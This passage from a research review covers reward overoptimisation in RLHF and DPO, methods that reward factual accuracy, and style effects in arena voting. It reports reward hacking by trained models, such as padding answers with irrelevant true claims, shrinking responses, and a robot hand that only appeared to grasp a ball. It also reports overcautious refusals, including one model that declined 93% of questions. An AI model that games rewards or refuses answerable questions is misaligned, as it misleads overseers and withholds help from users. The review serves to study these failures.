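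Collecting fresh comparisons should do more than a penalty, because it repairs the reward model where the policy has gone. Suppose a developer covers the distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds and trains a new reward model before each. If every round follows the same law and the distances add up, the total gain is

$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(\alpha - \beta \ln \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d + \beta \ln k).$$

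The extra gain is $\beta d \ln k$. Gao and colleagues derived this formula but did not test it. It can't hold for many rounds, because a policy has less left to gain as it improves, whereas the formula implies that four rounds, each taken to its peak, would give four times the gain of one. The prediction that more rounds help does agree with an earlier experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, in which raters preferred summaries from a policy whose comparisons were collected during training.

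### Why random errors are not enough

One explanation for overoptimisation is that selecting high scores also selects lucky errors. Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an independent error $Z$, both normally distributed with an average of zero. Among responses with proxy score $c$, the average gold reward is

$$E[X \mid X + Z = c] = c \, \frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X) + \text{Var}(Z)}.$$

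The fraction is the covariance of the gold and proxy rewards divided by the variance of the proxy. If the errors have the same variance as the gold reward, the fraction is one half. Responses that score 4 on the proxy then average 2 on the gold, and responses that score 6 average 3. Gao and colleagues call this regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

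Under these assumptions, the developer gets half the predicted improvement, but more optimisation never makes the output worse. Gao and colleagues prove that this holds approximately when errors are confined to a narrow range instead of normally distributed. The gold reward did fall in their experiments, so either the errors broke these assumptions or something else caused the fall. Occasional huge errors, for example, could lower the gold reward because an extremely high score would then be more likely to come from an error than from quality.

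Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation leads the policy to produce text unlike anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may learn to score longer answers higher without limit. The policy then keeps lengthening its answers past the point where length helps. They had seen policies in other experiments write very long answers when short ones would have been better. However, they present this explanation as an interpretation and did not measure which features of the text caused the fall.

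The Sydney Harbour Bridge calculations showed the same difference for factual errors. Random choices by raters weakened the correction, but only a bias towards the wrong date reversed it.

### Overoptimisation without a separate reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries, using DPO and two close relatives, IPO and SLiC, which apply different loss functions to the same gap in implied rewards. They tried seven weights on the KL penalty for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the models' win rate served as the gold reward.

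Runs allowed to move far from the starting policy often peaked after a quarter of one pass through the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to overoptimise almost at once, while the largest was less prone to it. IPO, which trains towards a fixed reward gap instead of an ever larger one, was more stable than the other two methods.

The reinforcement-learning law from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in $d$, the form of the best-of-$n$ law, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning law, so the data support a rise and then a fall in win rate but do not identify the curve's exact shape. Each evaluation used 256 posts, which gives a standard error of about three percentage points, so the evidence comes from the pattern across many runs.

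Among models of the same size, the win rate had little relation to the usual training statistics, namely the loss and the share of preference pairs that the policy's implied reward ordered correctly. A developer would need to evaluate the text separately to decide when to stop training.

Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the fact that preference pairs do not fully determine the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each winning once. If these two responses began with equal probabilities, the DPO loss is lowest whenever their probabilities remain equal. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 satisfy this, but so do 0.05, 0.05 and 0.9, with which the policy nearly always gives the response that nobody judged. In a small artificial task with a single preference pair, all three methods moved substantial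 probability to sequences outside the data.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one, starting from a limit on what comparisons can reveal. Each comparison involves two responses, so $M$ comparisons provide information about at most $2M$. In their idealised model, the gold rewards of different responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. The expected value of the best of $N$ such draws is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \ln N}$ above the average, so even a perfect use of the data has a ceiling. A KL budget of $K$ imposes another ceiling, $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. Together they give

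$$\text{gain} \leq \sigma \sqrt{2 \min\{K, \ln(1 + 2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all responses that could answer a given prompt, a rough measure of how far comparisons carry over between prompts. The best attainable gain grows in the same way, so it is roughly proportional to $\sqrt{\ln M}$ when data are the constraint. This is very slow growth. With $p = 1$, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the ceiling by only 37%.

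Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained ten versions of a proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For each version, they found the highest average gold reward that best-of-$n$ sampling reached on 128 new prompts, with $n$ up to 8,192. They fitted four formulas to the ten peaks. The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation that each formula explained, where 1 is a perfect fit. In the noisy runs, the gold model's choices were sampled using Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed about a third of the labels.

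| Proxy and labels | $\sqrt{\ln M}$ | $\ln M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, no noise | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |

The results rule out growth proportional to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. They barely distinguish $\sqrt{\ln M}$ from $\ln M$ for the smallest proxy, although the difference was statistically significant for the two larger proxies without noise. The researchers increased $M$ by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the experiment does not show the effect of more comparisons per prompt. Results from human raters are compatible with slow growth. Stiennon and colleagues found that each doubling of their data raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points.

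The safe amount of optimisation should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Ten times as much data would justify an increase in KL of $\ln 10$, or about 2.3. For best-of-$n$ sampling, KL is close to $\ln n - 1$, so the best $n$ should grow roughly in proportion to the number of comparisons. If $n = 100$ worked best with 10,000 comparisons, the best value with 100,000 should be around 1,000.

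This rule describes growth but doesn't give a starting value, because nobody knows $p$ for real prompts. The ceiling also doesn't explain why quality falls. In the idealised model, the gold reward would level off as optimisation continued if the reward model made the best possible use of the data. The fall comes from reward models that use the data less well, and a developer still has to measure where the peak is.

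### Ensembles and other mitigations

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the scores, for instance by averaging them or by subtracting a penalty when they disagree. According to the formula for random errors, if one reward model's errors have the same variance as the gold reward, half of any gain in proxy reward is a gain in gold reward. Averaging four such models with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter and raises that share to 80%.

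Averaging reward models does not remove errors that they share. All five reward models tested by Fein and colleagues gave lower scores to hedged answers, so an ensemble of them would too. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, conclude in their title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Ensembles also need a lot of compute, as Duan and colleagues point out, because the developer has to train and run several large models. Duan and colleagues report that their reward model built from non-negative factors reduces overoptimisation with a single network. Its gains were small on wrong answers that matched the right ones in style, so there is little reason to expect it to detect factual errors much better.

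Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, change how much the policy relies on the reward model without changing the reward model itself. Their method allows the true rewards for a prompt to differ from the reward model's by up to $\delta$ in total, and seeks the policy with the smallest worst-case regret. Regret is the gap between the policy's reward and the reward the best policy would have obtained had the true rewards been known.

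Suppose three responses have proxy rewards of 3, 2.5 and 0. A policy that only maximised the proxy reward would always choose the first. With $\delta = 2$, the solution assigns them probabilities of 0.625, 0.375 and 0. This splits the probability between the two leading responses, whose order might be wrong, and excludes the one far behind. As $\delta$ grows, the probabilities become more equal.

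In experiments, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43. PPO reached 1.20, and GRPO, a related algorithm that compares several responses to the same prompt, reached 1.27. A more pessimistic method, which maximises the worst-case reward itself, reached only 0.79. Caution can therefore reduce the gold reward more than overoptimisation does if it prevents the policy from using the reward model's good judgements. The highest peak was about 13% above GRPO's, but the judge was again a reward model, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement people would notice.

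### Faults that a gold model cannot register

Gao and colleagues acknowledge the main limit of their approach, which is that it measures the gap between the proxy and the labels but not the gap between the labels and what people want. They give the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to appear to grasp a ball without grasping it. A simulated judge's score is correct by definition, so the judge can't be fooled in this way. The proxy and gold models in the 2022 experiments also came from the same GPT-3 family. If both overvalued long or confident answers, the gold reward would rise as answers became longer or more confident, and the measured curve would understate the damage.

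The riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", from the same paper, illustrates the problem. The table shows the answer that a 12-million-parameter proxy selected as the number of samples increased.

| $n$ | Selected answer | Proxy reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 30 | Something used for stirring or moving liquid | 0.65 | −0.15 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
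| 3,000 | A bore hole drilled into rock | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

With ten samples, the proxy picked the right answer. With 30, it picked a wrong one, and the gold reward fell, as it should. But the gold model gave its highest score to the final answer, the pothole, which was also wrong. This is only one question, and gold rewards for single questions are much less regular than the averages, but it shows that a factually wrong answer can get a higher gold reward than a correct one.

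The gold reward is also a single number, so a fall in it could come from false statements, bad style or both. Rafailov and colleagues partly separated these by testing how well the length of a response predicted its implied reward. Length predicted more of the reward in small models and in models that had moved only a little from their starting point. They suggest that a model with limited capacity relies on simple features first. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between KL and win rate, but win rate still rose and then fell as KL increased, so length was not the only cause. None of these studies counted false statements at successive points on the curve, so they leave open whether factual accuracy deteriorates before style, after it or at the same time.

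## Experiments that reward factual accuracy directly

In ordinary RLHF, a false statement lowers the reward only if raters notice it and the reward model learns from their choices. Since 2023, researchers have tried checking the facts in a response directly and rewarding the policy for statements that pass. The checker is usually another language model with a search engine or a set of documents, so most of these experiments need few raters or none.

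### Claim precision and short answers

The checker first splits a response into claims. "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes" makes three: the place, the year and the prizes. FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, does this for biographies. VeriScore, published by Song, Kim and Iyyer in 2024, covers other subjects too. It extracts only claims that evidence could confirm and compares each one with web search results. If the evidence supports $S$ of the $T$ claims in a response, claim precision is

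$$P = \frac{S}{T}.$$

Suppose a biography makes 20 claims and evidence supports 14 of them, for a precision of 0.7. Adding a claim that has a probability $p$ of being right changes the expected precision to $(14 + p)/21$, which is above 0.7 only if $p$ is above 0.7. A policy rewarded for precision alone therefore increases its expected reward by dropping any claim that is less likely to be right than the response's average claim. Each cut raises the average, so the response with the highest expected reward is the single claim most likely to be true.

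VeriScore counters this with a measure of recall, $R_K = \min(1, S/K)$, where $K$ is the number of supported claims that a good answer should contain. The combined score is

$$F_1@K = \frac{2 P R_K}{P + R_K}.$$

With $K = 20$, the biography scores 0.7 and a single true claim scores about 0.1. But $K$ is usually the median number of supported claims among the responses being compared, so it depends on which models are compared. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* that changing the set of models could shift the score of identical responses by more than 0.1.

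Rewarding a model for avoiding unsupported claims can lead it to say less. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, tried a reward of 1 if the checker found no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise. If each claim has a 95% chance of passing, a response with 16 claims earns this reward 44% of the time, and one with 8 claims earns it 66% of the time. In early runs on an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, responses shrank sharply within a few training steps, so the researchers added a penalty for very short answers. Even with the penalty, claims per response fell from 19.4 to 8.6. The share of fully supported responses rose from 21% to 51%, but the responses covered only 16% of the content that a good answer needed, down from 36% before training.

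### Feedback on single sentences and words

A reward for the whole response also doesn't show which claim was wrong. In 2023, Zeqiu Wu and colleagues addressed this by having raters mark where an answer went wrong and what kind of fault it was. They trained separate reward models for irrelevant text, unsupported facts and missing information. The factual reward model scored each sentence, so a false sentence lowered its own reward but not those of the sentences around it. The researchers reported better answers than they got from training on overall preferences. This is more encouraging than the earlier attempt to use raters' highlights in book summarisation, which brought no benefit.

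*BALTO* applies the idea to single tokens, with a language model in place of the raters. It tests faithfulness to supplied documents. On financial questions, only 2.8% of the tokens in an average response by an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model were hallucinated, yet in 95% of cases at least one of eight responses to the same question contained an error. Let $N^-$ be the number of tokens responsible for errors and $N^+$ the number in supported claims. Each token then gets the following weight in the policy update:

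$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is responsible for an error,} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If a response has two wrong tokens and 40 tokens in supported claims, each of the 40 gets a weight of 0.05, and all the weights add up to zero. If a response has no errors, every weight is zero, so the policy gains nothing by padding the response with safe facts.

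On the financial questions, the share of responses without errors rose from 34.6% to 92.5%. Rewarding whole responses for their share of correct claims did almost as well, at 91.7%, but preserved less information (51 compared with 58, on a scale where the untrained model's responses count as 100). Even at 58, the loss of information is large. When the researchers multiplied the two measures to get an overall score, the 4-billion-parameter model scored higher before training than after on two of the three test sets.

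The method also depends on an accurate checker. When the researchers relabelled 20% of the correct tokens as errors, the share of error-free responses fell from 92.5% to 76.5%. Hiding 20% of the real errors lowered it only to 87.5%. The researchers needed people to measure how often the checker was wrong. In a sample of 90 responses, it caught 92% of the false claims, but 19% of the claims it flagged were true.

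### Preference pairs ranked by fact checks

Fact checks can also replace human raters in DPO. In FactTune, which Tian, Mitchell and colleagues introduced in 2023, the model writes several responses to a prompt, FActScore scores them for claim precision, and the higher-scoring response in each pair becomes the preferred one.

FLAME (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) changes the supervised stage as well. A classifier separates requests for facts from other instructions. For factual requests, FLAME trains the model on its own answers, to avoid introducing facts it did not learn in pretraining, and then uses fact checks to rank the answers in each DPO pair. For other instructions, it trains the model on responses written by people and ranks the answers using a reward for following instructions. FLAME therefore still relies on human judgement of what makes a good reply where there are few facts to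 check.

The table gives FActScores for biographies written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. The last column comes from a later rerun by Amatya and colleagues that used different judges, so scores should be compared only within a column.

| Training | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary supervised | 44.7 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary supervised, then ordinary DPO | 42.3 | 51.6 |
| Fact-aware supervised | 49.5 | 54.6 |
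| FLAME: both stages fact-aware | 47.9 | 54.2 |

FLAME beat the ordinary two-stage training in both columns, but the DPO stage never raised the biography score. Ranking pairs by fact checks reduced the drop from 2.4 points to 1.6 in the published figures and from 2.3 to 0.4 in the rerun. In the published results, most of FLAME's advantage was already present after supervised fine-tuning.

FactAlign, a 2024 method by Chao-Wei Huang and Yun-Nung Chen, labels responses individually instead of comparing them in pairs. A response counts as desirable if its $F_1@100$ is above the model's average. FactAlign also labels each sentence separately.

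### Flipping pairs in which the false answer won

Most developers already have preference data, and some of it favours false answers. In *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026) give the example of a question about the capital of Australia, where annotators might prefer "Sydney, its largest and most iconic city" to the bare reply "Canberra". Their method, F-DPO, uses GPT-4o-mini to label each response as factual or hallucinated. If the preferred response is hallucinated and the rejected one is factual, F-DPO swaps them. If both have the same label, it keeps the original preference.

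F-DPO also adds a margin to the DPO loss:

$$L = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda d)\big).$$

Here $\beta m$ is the gap between the two responses' implied rewards, as in ordinary DPO, and $d$ is 1 if the preferred response is factual and the rejected one is hallucinated, and 0 otherwise. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the usual default for DPO, a pair with $d = 1$ starts with a loss of about 10 instead of 0.693, and its weight in the gradient starts near 1 instead of at 0.5. The weight stays close to 1 until $m$ approaches 100, so training keeps increasing $m$ for these pairs long after the model ranks them correctly.

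The researchers built 45,000 pairs from a public preference dataset and added answers in which a language model had inserted errors. GPT-4o-mini then scored the trained models' answers from 0 to 10, and any score below 5 counted as a hallucination. The table gives hallucination rates for four of the seven models, on the researchers' own test questions and on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 general instructions.

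| Model | Own test: untrained | Own test: DPO | Own test: F-DPO | AlpacaEval: untrained | AlpacaEval: F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% | 1.7% | 3.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% | 0.9% | 0.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |

Ordinary DPO raised the hallucination rate on the researchers' test for five of the seven models, which is further evidence that preference data can make factual errors more common. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on all seven and better than no training on six. Flipping the labels and adding the margin each helped most models. For Qwen2.5 14B, the rate was 8.0% with ordinary DPO, 3.6% with flipping alone, 3.2% with the margin alone, and 0.8% with both.

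The improvement nearly disappeared on AlpacaEval, partly because the judge found few errors there to begin with. Qwen3 8B, which gained most on the first test, got slightly worse. But on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, Qwen2.5 14B's score rose from 50.0% to 58.5%, while ordinary DPO lowered it to 47.2%.

I would put more weight on TruthfulQA than on the first test, because GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and graded the first test.

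The factuality scores correlated well (0.8) with human annotations on a sample of outputs, but they also reflected things other than factual accuracy. One prompt asked for a guide to breaking an agency's encryption. The ordinary DPO model complied and scored 1 out of 10 for factuality because the request was illegal and unethical, while the F-DPO model refused and scored 9. Some of the measured fall in hallucination may therefore come from more refusals of harmful requests.

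### Rewards computed during training

Online methods check each new response as the policy writes it, instead of ranking pairs collected in advance. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used VeriScore in this way, with the reward

$$r = \frac{S}{1 + T} + \lambda \ln(1 + S) + \mu R_{\text{rel}}.$$

The first term is close to claim precision, but the extra 1 in the denominator favours longer answers. A single supported claim scores 0.5, seven out of ten score 0.64, and 14 out of 20 score 0.67. The second term rewards detail, and the third is a bonus if a language model prefers the response to a reference answer. They reported that this raised Llama 3.1 8B's claim precision from 25.9% to 47.1% on biographies, and from 60.2% to 79.7% on Alpaca-Fact, the fact-seeking part of AlpacaEval.

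Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) used a simpler reward: 1 if a checker finds no contradiction between the response and retrieved documents, and 0 otherwise. A single contradicted claim reduces the reward to 0, but a claim that the documents neither support nor contradict does not lower the reward.

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Only Say What You Know*, reran both rewards as baselines for their own method, which scores each step of the model's reasoning with VeriScore and labels it reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrites the final answer to leave out anything based on unreliable steps, and the model is trained to imitate the result. The table gives averages over five test sets.

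| Model and training | Precision | Recall | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, before | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
| VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| No-contradiction reward | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Reliability labels | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, before | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| No-contradiction reward | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Reliability labels | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |

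Both rewards led Llama to state more true facts, but the share of its claims that were false hardly changed. They had little effect on Qwen3 8B. The imitation method raised precision by 8 to 11 points. However, Luo and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves, and they used VeriScore both to produce their training labels and to measure the outcome.

### Credit for "I don't know"

For a short question with a known answer, the checker only has to compare the response with the reference. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining to answer and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has a probability $p$ of being right, the average reward for answering is $2p - 1$, so it should answer only when $p$ is above one half. If declining were scored as a wrong answer, guessing would be better than declining whenever the model had any chance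 of being right.

The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. They reported results for 100 questions.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8 | 43.5 | 7.7 |
| Supervised | 50.7 | 49.3 | 0 |
| RLHF | 52.7 | 39.7 | 7.6 |
| Reward for right or wrong only | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 |
| Reward with credit for declining | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |

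The three-way reward more than halved the number of wrong answers. Refusals replaced about two thirds of the eliminated wrong answers, and correct answers replaced the other third. Without documents, the model showed no gain in knowledge on average over four test sets: wrong answers fell from 53.1% to 20.5%, but correct answers also fell slightly, from 32.1% to 31.0%. The model had learned when to decline, as one would expect from training that reweights responses it could already write.

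Choosing the reward for declining to answer is a value judgement that a fact checker can't make. With a reward of $a$, the model should answer only when its probability of being right, $p$, is above $(1 + a)/2$, so a reward of 0.5 raises the threshold to 75% and −0.5 lowers it to 25%. Training with +0.5 gave 50.5 right and 15.8 wrong answers per 100 questions, while −0.5 gave 57.7 right and 26.9 wrong. Wei and colleagues found that a reward of zero gave the best score when wrong answers were subtracted from right ones. If each refusal also added half a point to that score, the model trained with +0.5 would beat the one trained with zero, 51.6 to 49.2.

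### Rewarding the content an answer should have

A long answer can't simply be right, wrong or withheld. Wang and colleagues tried to stop their policy from saying less by giving each question a rubric, a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash wrote the checklists and a third model merged them, so models also decided what a useful answer should contain. Their best-balanced reward was

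$$r = 0.5\,G + 0.4\,C + 0.1\,R_{\text{rel}},$$

where $G$ is 1 if no sentence is unsupported, $C$ is coverage of the rubric, and $R_{\text{rel}}$ is 1 if a judge prefers the response to one from the untrained model. The table shows results for Qwen3 4B.

| Reward | Fully supported responses | Rubric coverage | Claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 21.4% | 45.9% | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 33.4% | 11.7 |
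| Support, number of facts and judge's preference | 30.8% | 41.8% | 19.9 |
| Support, rubric and judge's preference | 27.3% | 49.9% | 24.9 |
| Rubric only | 9.7% | 54.6% | 36.0 |

The combined reward improved both support and coverage, but its gain in support was less than half that of the strictest reward. The gains came from tasks with documents or reference texts to draw on. When Qwen3 4B wrote biographies from memory, about 10% were fully supported before training and fewer than 1% after training with any of the rewards.

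### Rerunning five methods

Nearly all these results come from the teams that designed the methods, each using its own models, questions and judges. In October 2026, Amatya and colleagues published the first independent reproduction of five of the methods: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FAITH and what they call FactGRPO, the VeriScore reward of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. KnowRL and FAITH, both from 2026, train on short questions. KnowRL's correctness reward is +2 for a right answer, +1 for declining and −1 for a wrong answer, so declining has the higher expected reward when the probability $p$ of answering correctly is below two thirds. FAITH estimates whether the model knows the answer, adds the estimate to the prompt and rewards suitable refusals.

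None of the five reproduced completely in its original setting.

| Method and measure | Published | Rerun |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME, biography score compared with ordinary training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME, helpfulness win rate against ordinary training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign, change in $F_1@100$ after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
| KnowRL released model, accuracy on attempted questions | 1.9% to 4.6% | 2.0% to 5.7% |
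| FactGRPO, biography precision | 25.9% to 47.1% | 35.8% to 36.9% |
| FAITH without its retrieval stage, average precision | +1.2 | +0.3 |

KnowRL's figures match the published ones but are misleading. The released model declined 93% of 500 questions, up from 10%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two. Accuracy rose only because the measure excludes declined questions. FAITH, by contrast, almost never declined, even though 17 to 56% of the questions in each set were unknown by its own estimates.

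The strongest evidence for any of the five comes from FactAlign's released model. It scored 2.7 points higher than its starting model on the same 190 prompts (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2). Unsupported claims fell from 14.7 to 12.0 per response, and supported claims rose from 30.5 to 32.4. The gain was similar with a different source of evidence. The retrained version did worse, but it was a smaller model and its training lacked the general preference data used in the original.

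### One model and one benchmark

Amatya and colleagues then used all five methods to train Llama 3.1 8B and tested the resulting models on the same questions. The table's middle columns show results for 490 biographies, where an asterisk marks a significant difference from the untrained model. The combined score is $F_1@20$.

| Method | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, relevant claims only | Combined score, relevant claims only | TruthfulQA accuracy |
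|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 12.0 | 35.1% | 28.3% | 0.325 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 10.6 | 33.8% | 29.4% | 0.324 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 11.7 | 34.3% | 28.4% | 0.326 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 11.3 | 28.1%* | 23.7%* | 0.291* | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 10.1 | 34.2% | 30.1% | 0.342* | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 0.4 | 37.4% | 37.2%* | 0.036* | 17.0% |

No method was significantly better than the untrained model overall. Only two long-form scores improved significantly, both on biographies after the researchers had removed irrelevant claims. FAITH had higher precision, but its biographies were about three words long. FactGRPO had a slightly higher combined score, but the gain of 0.017 was no longer significant when $K$ rose from 20 to 23. No score improved significantly on Alpaca-Fact.

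FactGRPO also became worse at judging when to answer. Of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, a set of short, hard questions, the untrained model got 34 right and 154 wrong and declined the rest. FactGRPO got 52 right and 534 wrong. Under TruthRL's scoring rule, the total would fall from −120 to −482.

The supervised stage, rather than the rewards, caused some of this. FactGRPO and FAITH had already lost their accuracy on TruthfulQA when reinforcement learning began. FAITH's biographies had also shrunk from 274 words to three, because its demonstrations were short answers to short questions. Across the methods, the later stage changed long-form precision and combined scores by less than three points. It made little difference whether that stage used new responses or a fixed set of preference data.

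### True but irrelevant claims

Claim precision gives full credit to a true statement even if it doesn't answer the question. When a FactGRPO model was asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, it replied that it knew nothing about him, then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil and named some famous ones. The factual part of its reward was 0.93 and the relevance part was zero. This model was trained without the relevance reward, but including it changed little because it could add at most 0.1 to the total.

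Irrelevant claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. Amatya and colleagues describe this as reward hacking and show that the reward rises with the number of irrelevant claims. But the other methods that wrote full biographies included such claims at least as often, in up to 46% of biographies, although their rewards were different. FactGRPO's average reward also rose only from 0.704 to 0.718 during training. The experiment therefore does not show that the reward caused padding, although the reward clearly permits it.

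Removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on Alpaca-Fact, for every method that answered at length. These drops are upper limits because the filter removed relevant claims too. Two of the researchers labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, only 55% of the removed claims were irrelevant. VeriScore was also too strict, as it was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Both researchers found support for the other 35% in the search results.

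The choice of evidence affected the results more than the choice of training method. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web lowered measured precision by about 20 points and changed the ranking of the models. When checked against Wikipedia, FactGRPO was significantly more precise than the untrained model.

### How far the negative result reaches

FactGRPO had the least fair test. It ran for 400 steps, 11% of the published training, and the researchers adjusted only a small set of added parameters, whereas the original training adjusted the whole model. The flat result is therefore weak evidence about what the full training would do. The rerun by Luo and colleagues provides more evidence, since it used the same kind of reward on the same base model and also found almost no change in precision. Unlike the short run, it found an increase in true claims per response.

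FLAME's defining feature is that the model learns to imitate its own answers to factual questions. The test on the common benchmark left this out and instead trained Llama 3.1 8B on answers written by Llama 2 70B. The separate 70B rerun was closer to the original and recovered about half of the published gain. Both tests used substitutes for unreleased reward models, which may explain part of the rerun's drop in helpfulness. KnowRL was designed for short questions, so its poor results on biographies are evidence against using it more widely, but not against using it for its original purpose.

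The reproduction tested each method with a single training run on one fairly small model that Meta had already tuned as an assistant, so it could have missed a small average benefit. It should still have detected a gain of 20 points, because the benchmark could detect a difference of 0.017 in the combined score. The reproduction is therefore good evidence that the largest published gains depend on particular models, data and judges, but weaker evidence that rewarding accuracy has no effect.

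TruthRL, F-DPO, BALTO and the rubric rewards were not among the five. TruthRL's result is less exposed to these faults, because its questions have reference answers and its rate of wrong answers was between 18% and 20% with each of three judge models. For the rewards for longer answers, language models still decide which claims are true and which content matters, in training and in most of the tests.

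## Public votes and the behaviour of released assistants

On a public voting site, or arena, a user writes a prompt and two anonymous models answer it side by side. The user votes for one answer or declares a tie, and then learns the models' names. The best-known site is Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, whose votes trained one of the reward models in Wen's reading experiment. The French government runs another, Compar:IA. These sites rank models by fitting the Bradley-Terry model, with one number for each model instead of one reward for each response.

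### How style control works

A model could climb such a ranking by formatting its answers attractively. Style control therefore adds the differences in presentation to the formula:

$$P(A \text{ wins}) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_f \gamma_f\, \Delta_f\Big).$$

Here $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, and $\Delta_f$ is how many standard deviations more of a feature $f$, such as bold text, the first answer has than the second. The weight $\gamma_f$ is estimated from the votes. Suppose model A wins 60% of its votes against B, always uses one standard deviation more bold text than B, and $\gamma$ for bold is 0.17. A 60% win rate corresponds to log-odds of 0.405. Subtracting 0.17 leaves about 0.23, so A should win about 56% of votes if both models use bold equally.

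Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, applied this to about 137,000 French votes between 116 models on Compar:IA. The table shows how much the odds of winning rise when an answer has one standard deviation more of a feature. The last column uses about 127,000 votes because the language measures were missing for some answers.

| Feature | Alone | With other formatting | With length and language too |
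|---|---|---|---|
| Bold text | +27.0% | +19.0% | +11.0% |
| Headers | +22.3% | +9.1% | +6.8% |
| Lists | +16.8% | +6.6% | +1.7% (not significant) |
| Length | | | +8.3% |
| Varied vocabulary | | | +16.8% |

Long answers also tend to have more bold text and lists, so the estimate for each feature depends on which others are in the formula. The estimates for bold text and varied vocabulary changed least. The researchers measured variety as the share of different words within a moving window of 50 words, a measure almost unrelated to an answer's length. This measure may partly reflect technical terms rather than good writing. All these associations are modest. In an otherwise even contest, an increase of one standard deviation is associated with a win rate of 52.6% for bold text and 53.9% for varied vocabulary.

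Bold text was less strongly associated with winning in longer conversations. The association was +15.8% when people voted after one exchange and +3.1% when they voted after several, while the association for vocabulary hardly changed. People who have seen more of a model's work may rely less on its appearance. But users choose whether to continue a conversation, so the two groups of votes may differ in other ways.

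### Bias or quality

Bold text can sway a voter regardless of what the answer says. It can also help a reader find the dose in a long answer about a medicine, in which case style control removes credit for something useful. Better models may also organise their answers better. The votes alone aren't enough to tell which of these explains why voters prefer formatted answers.

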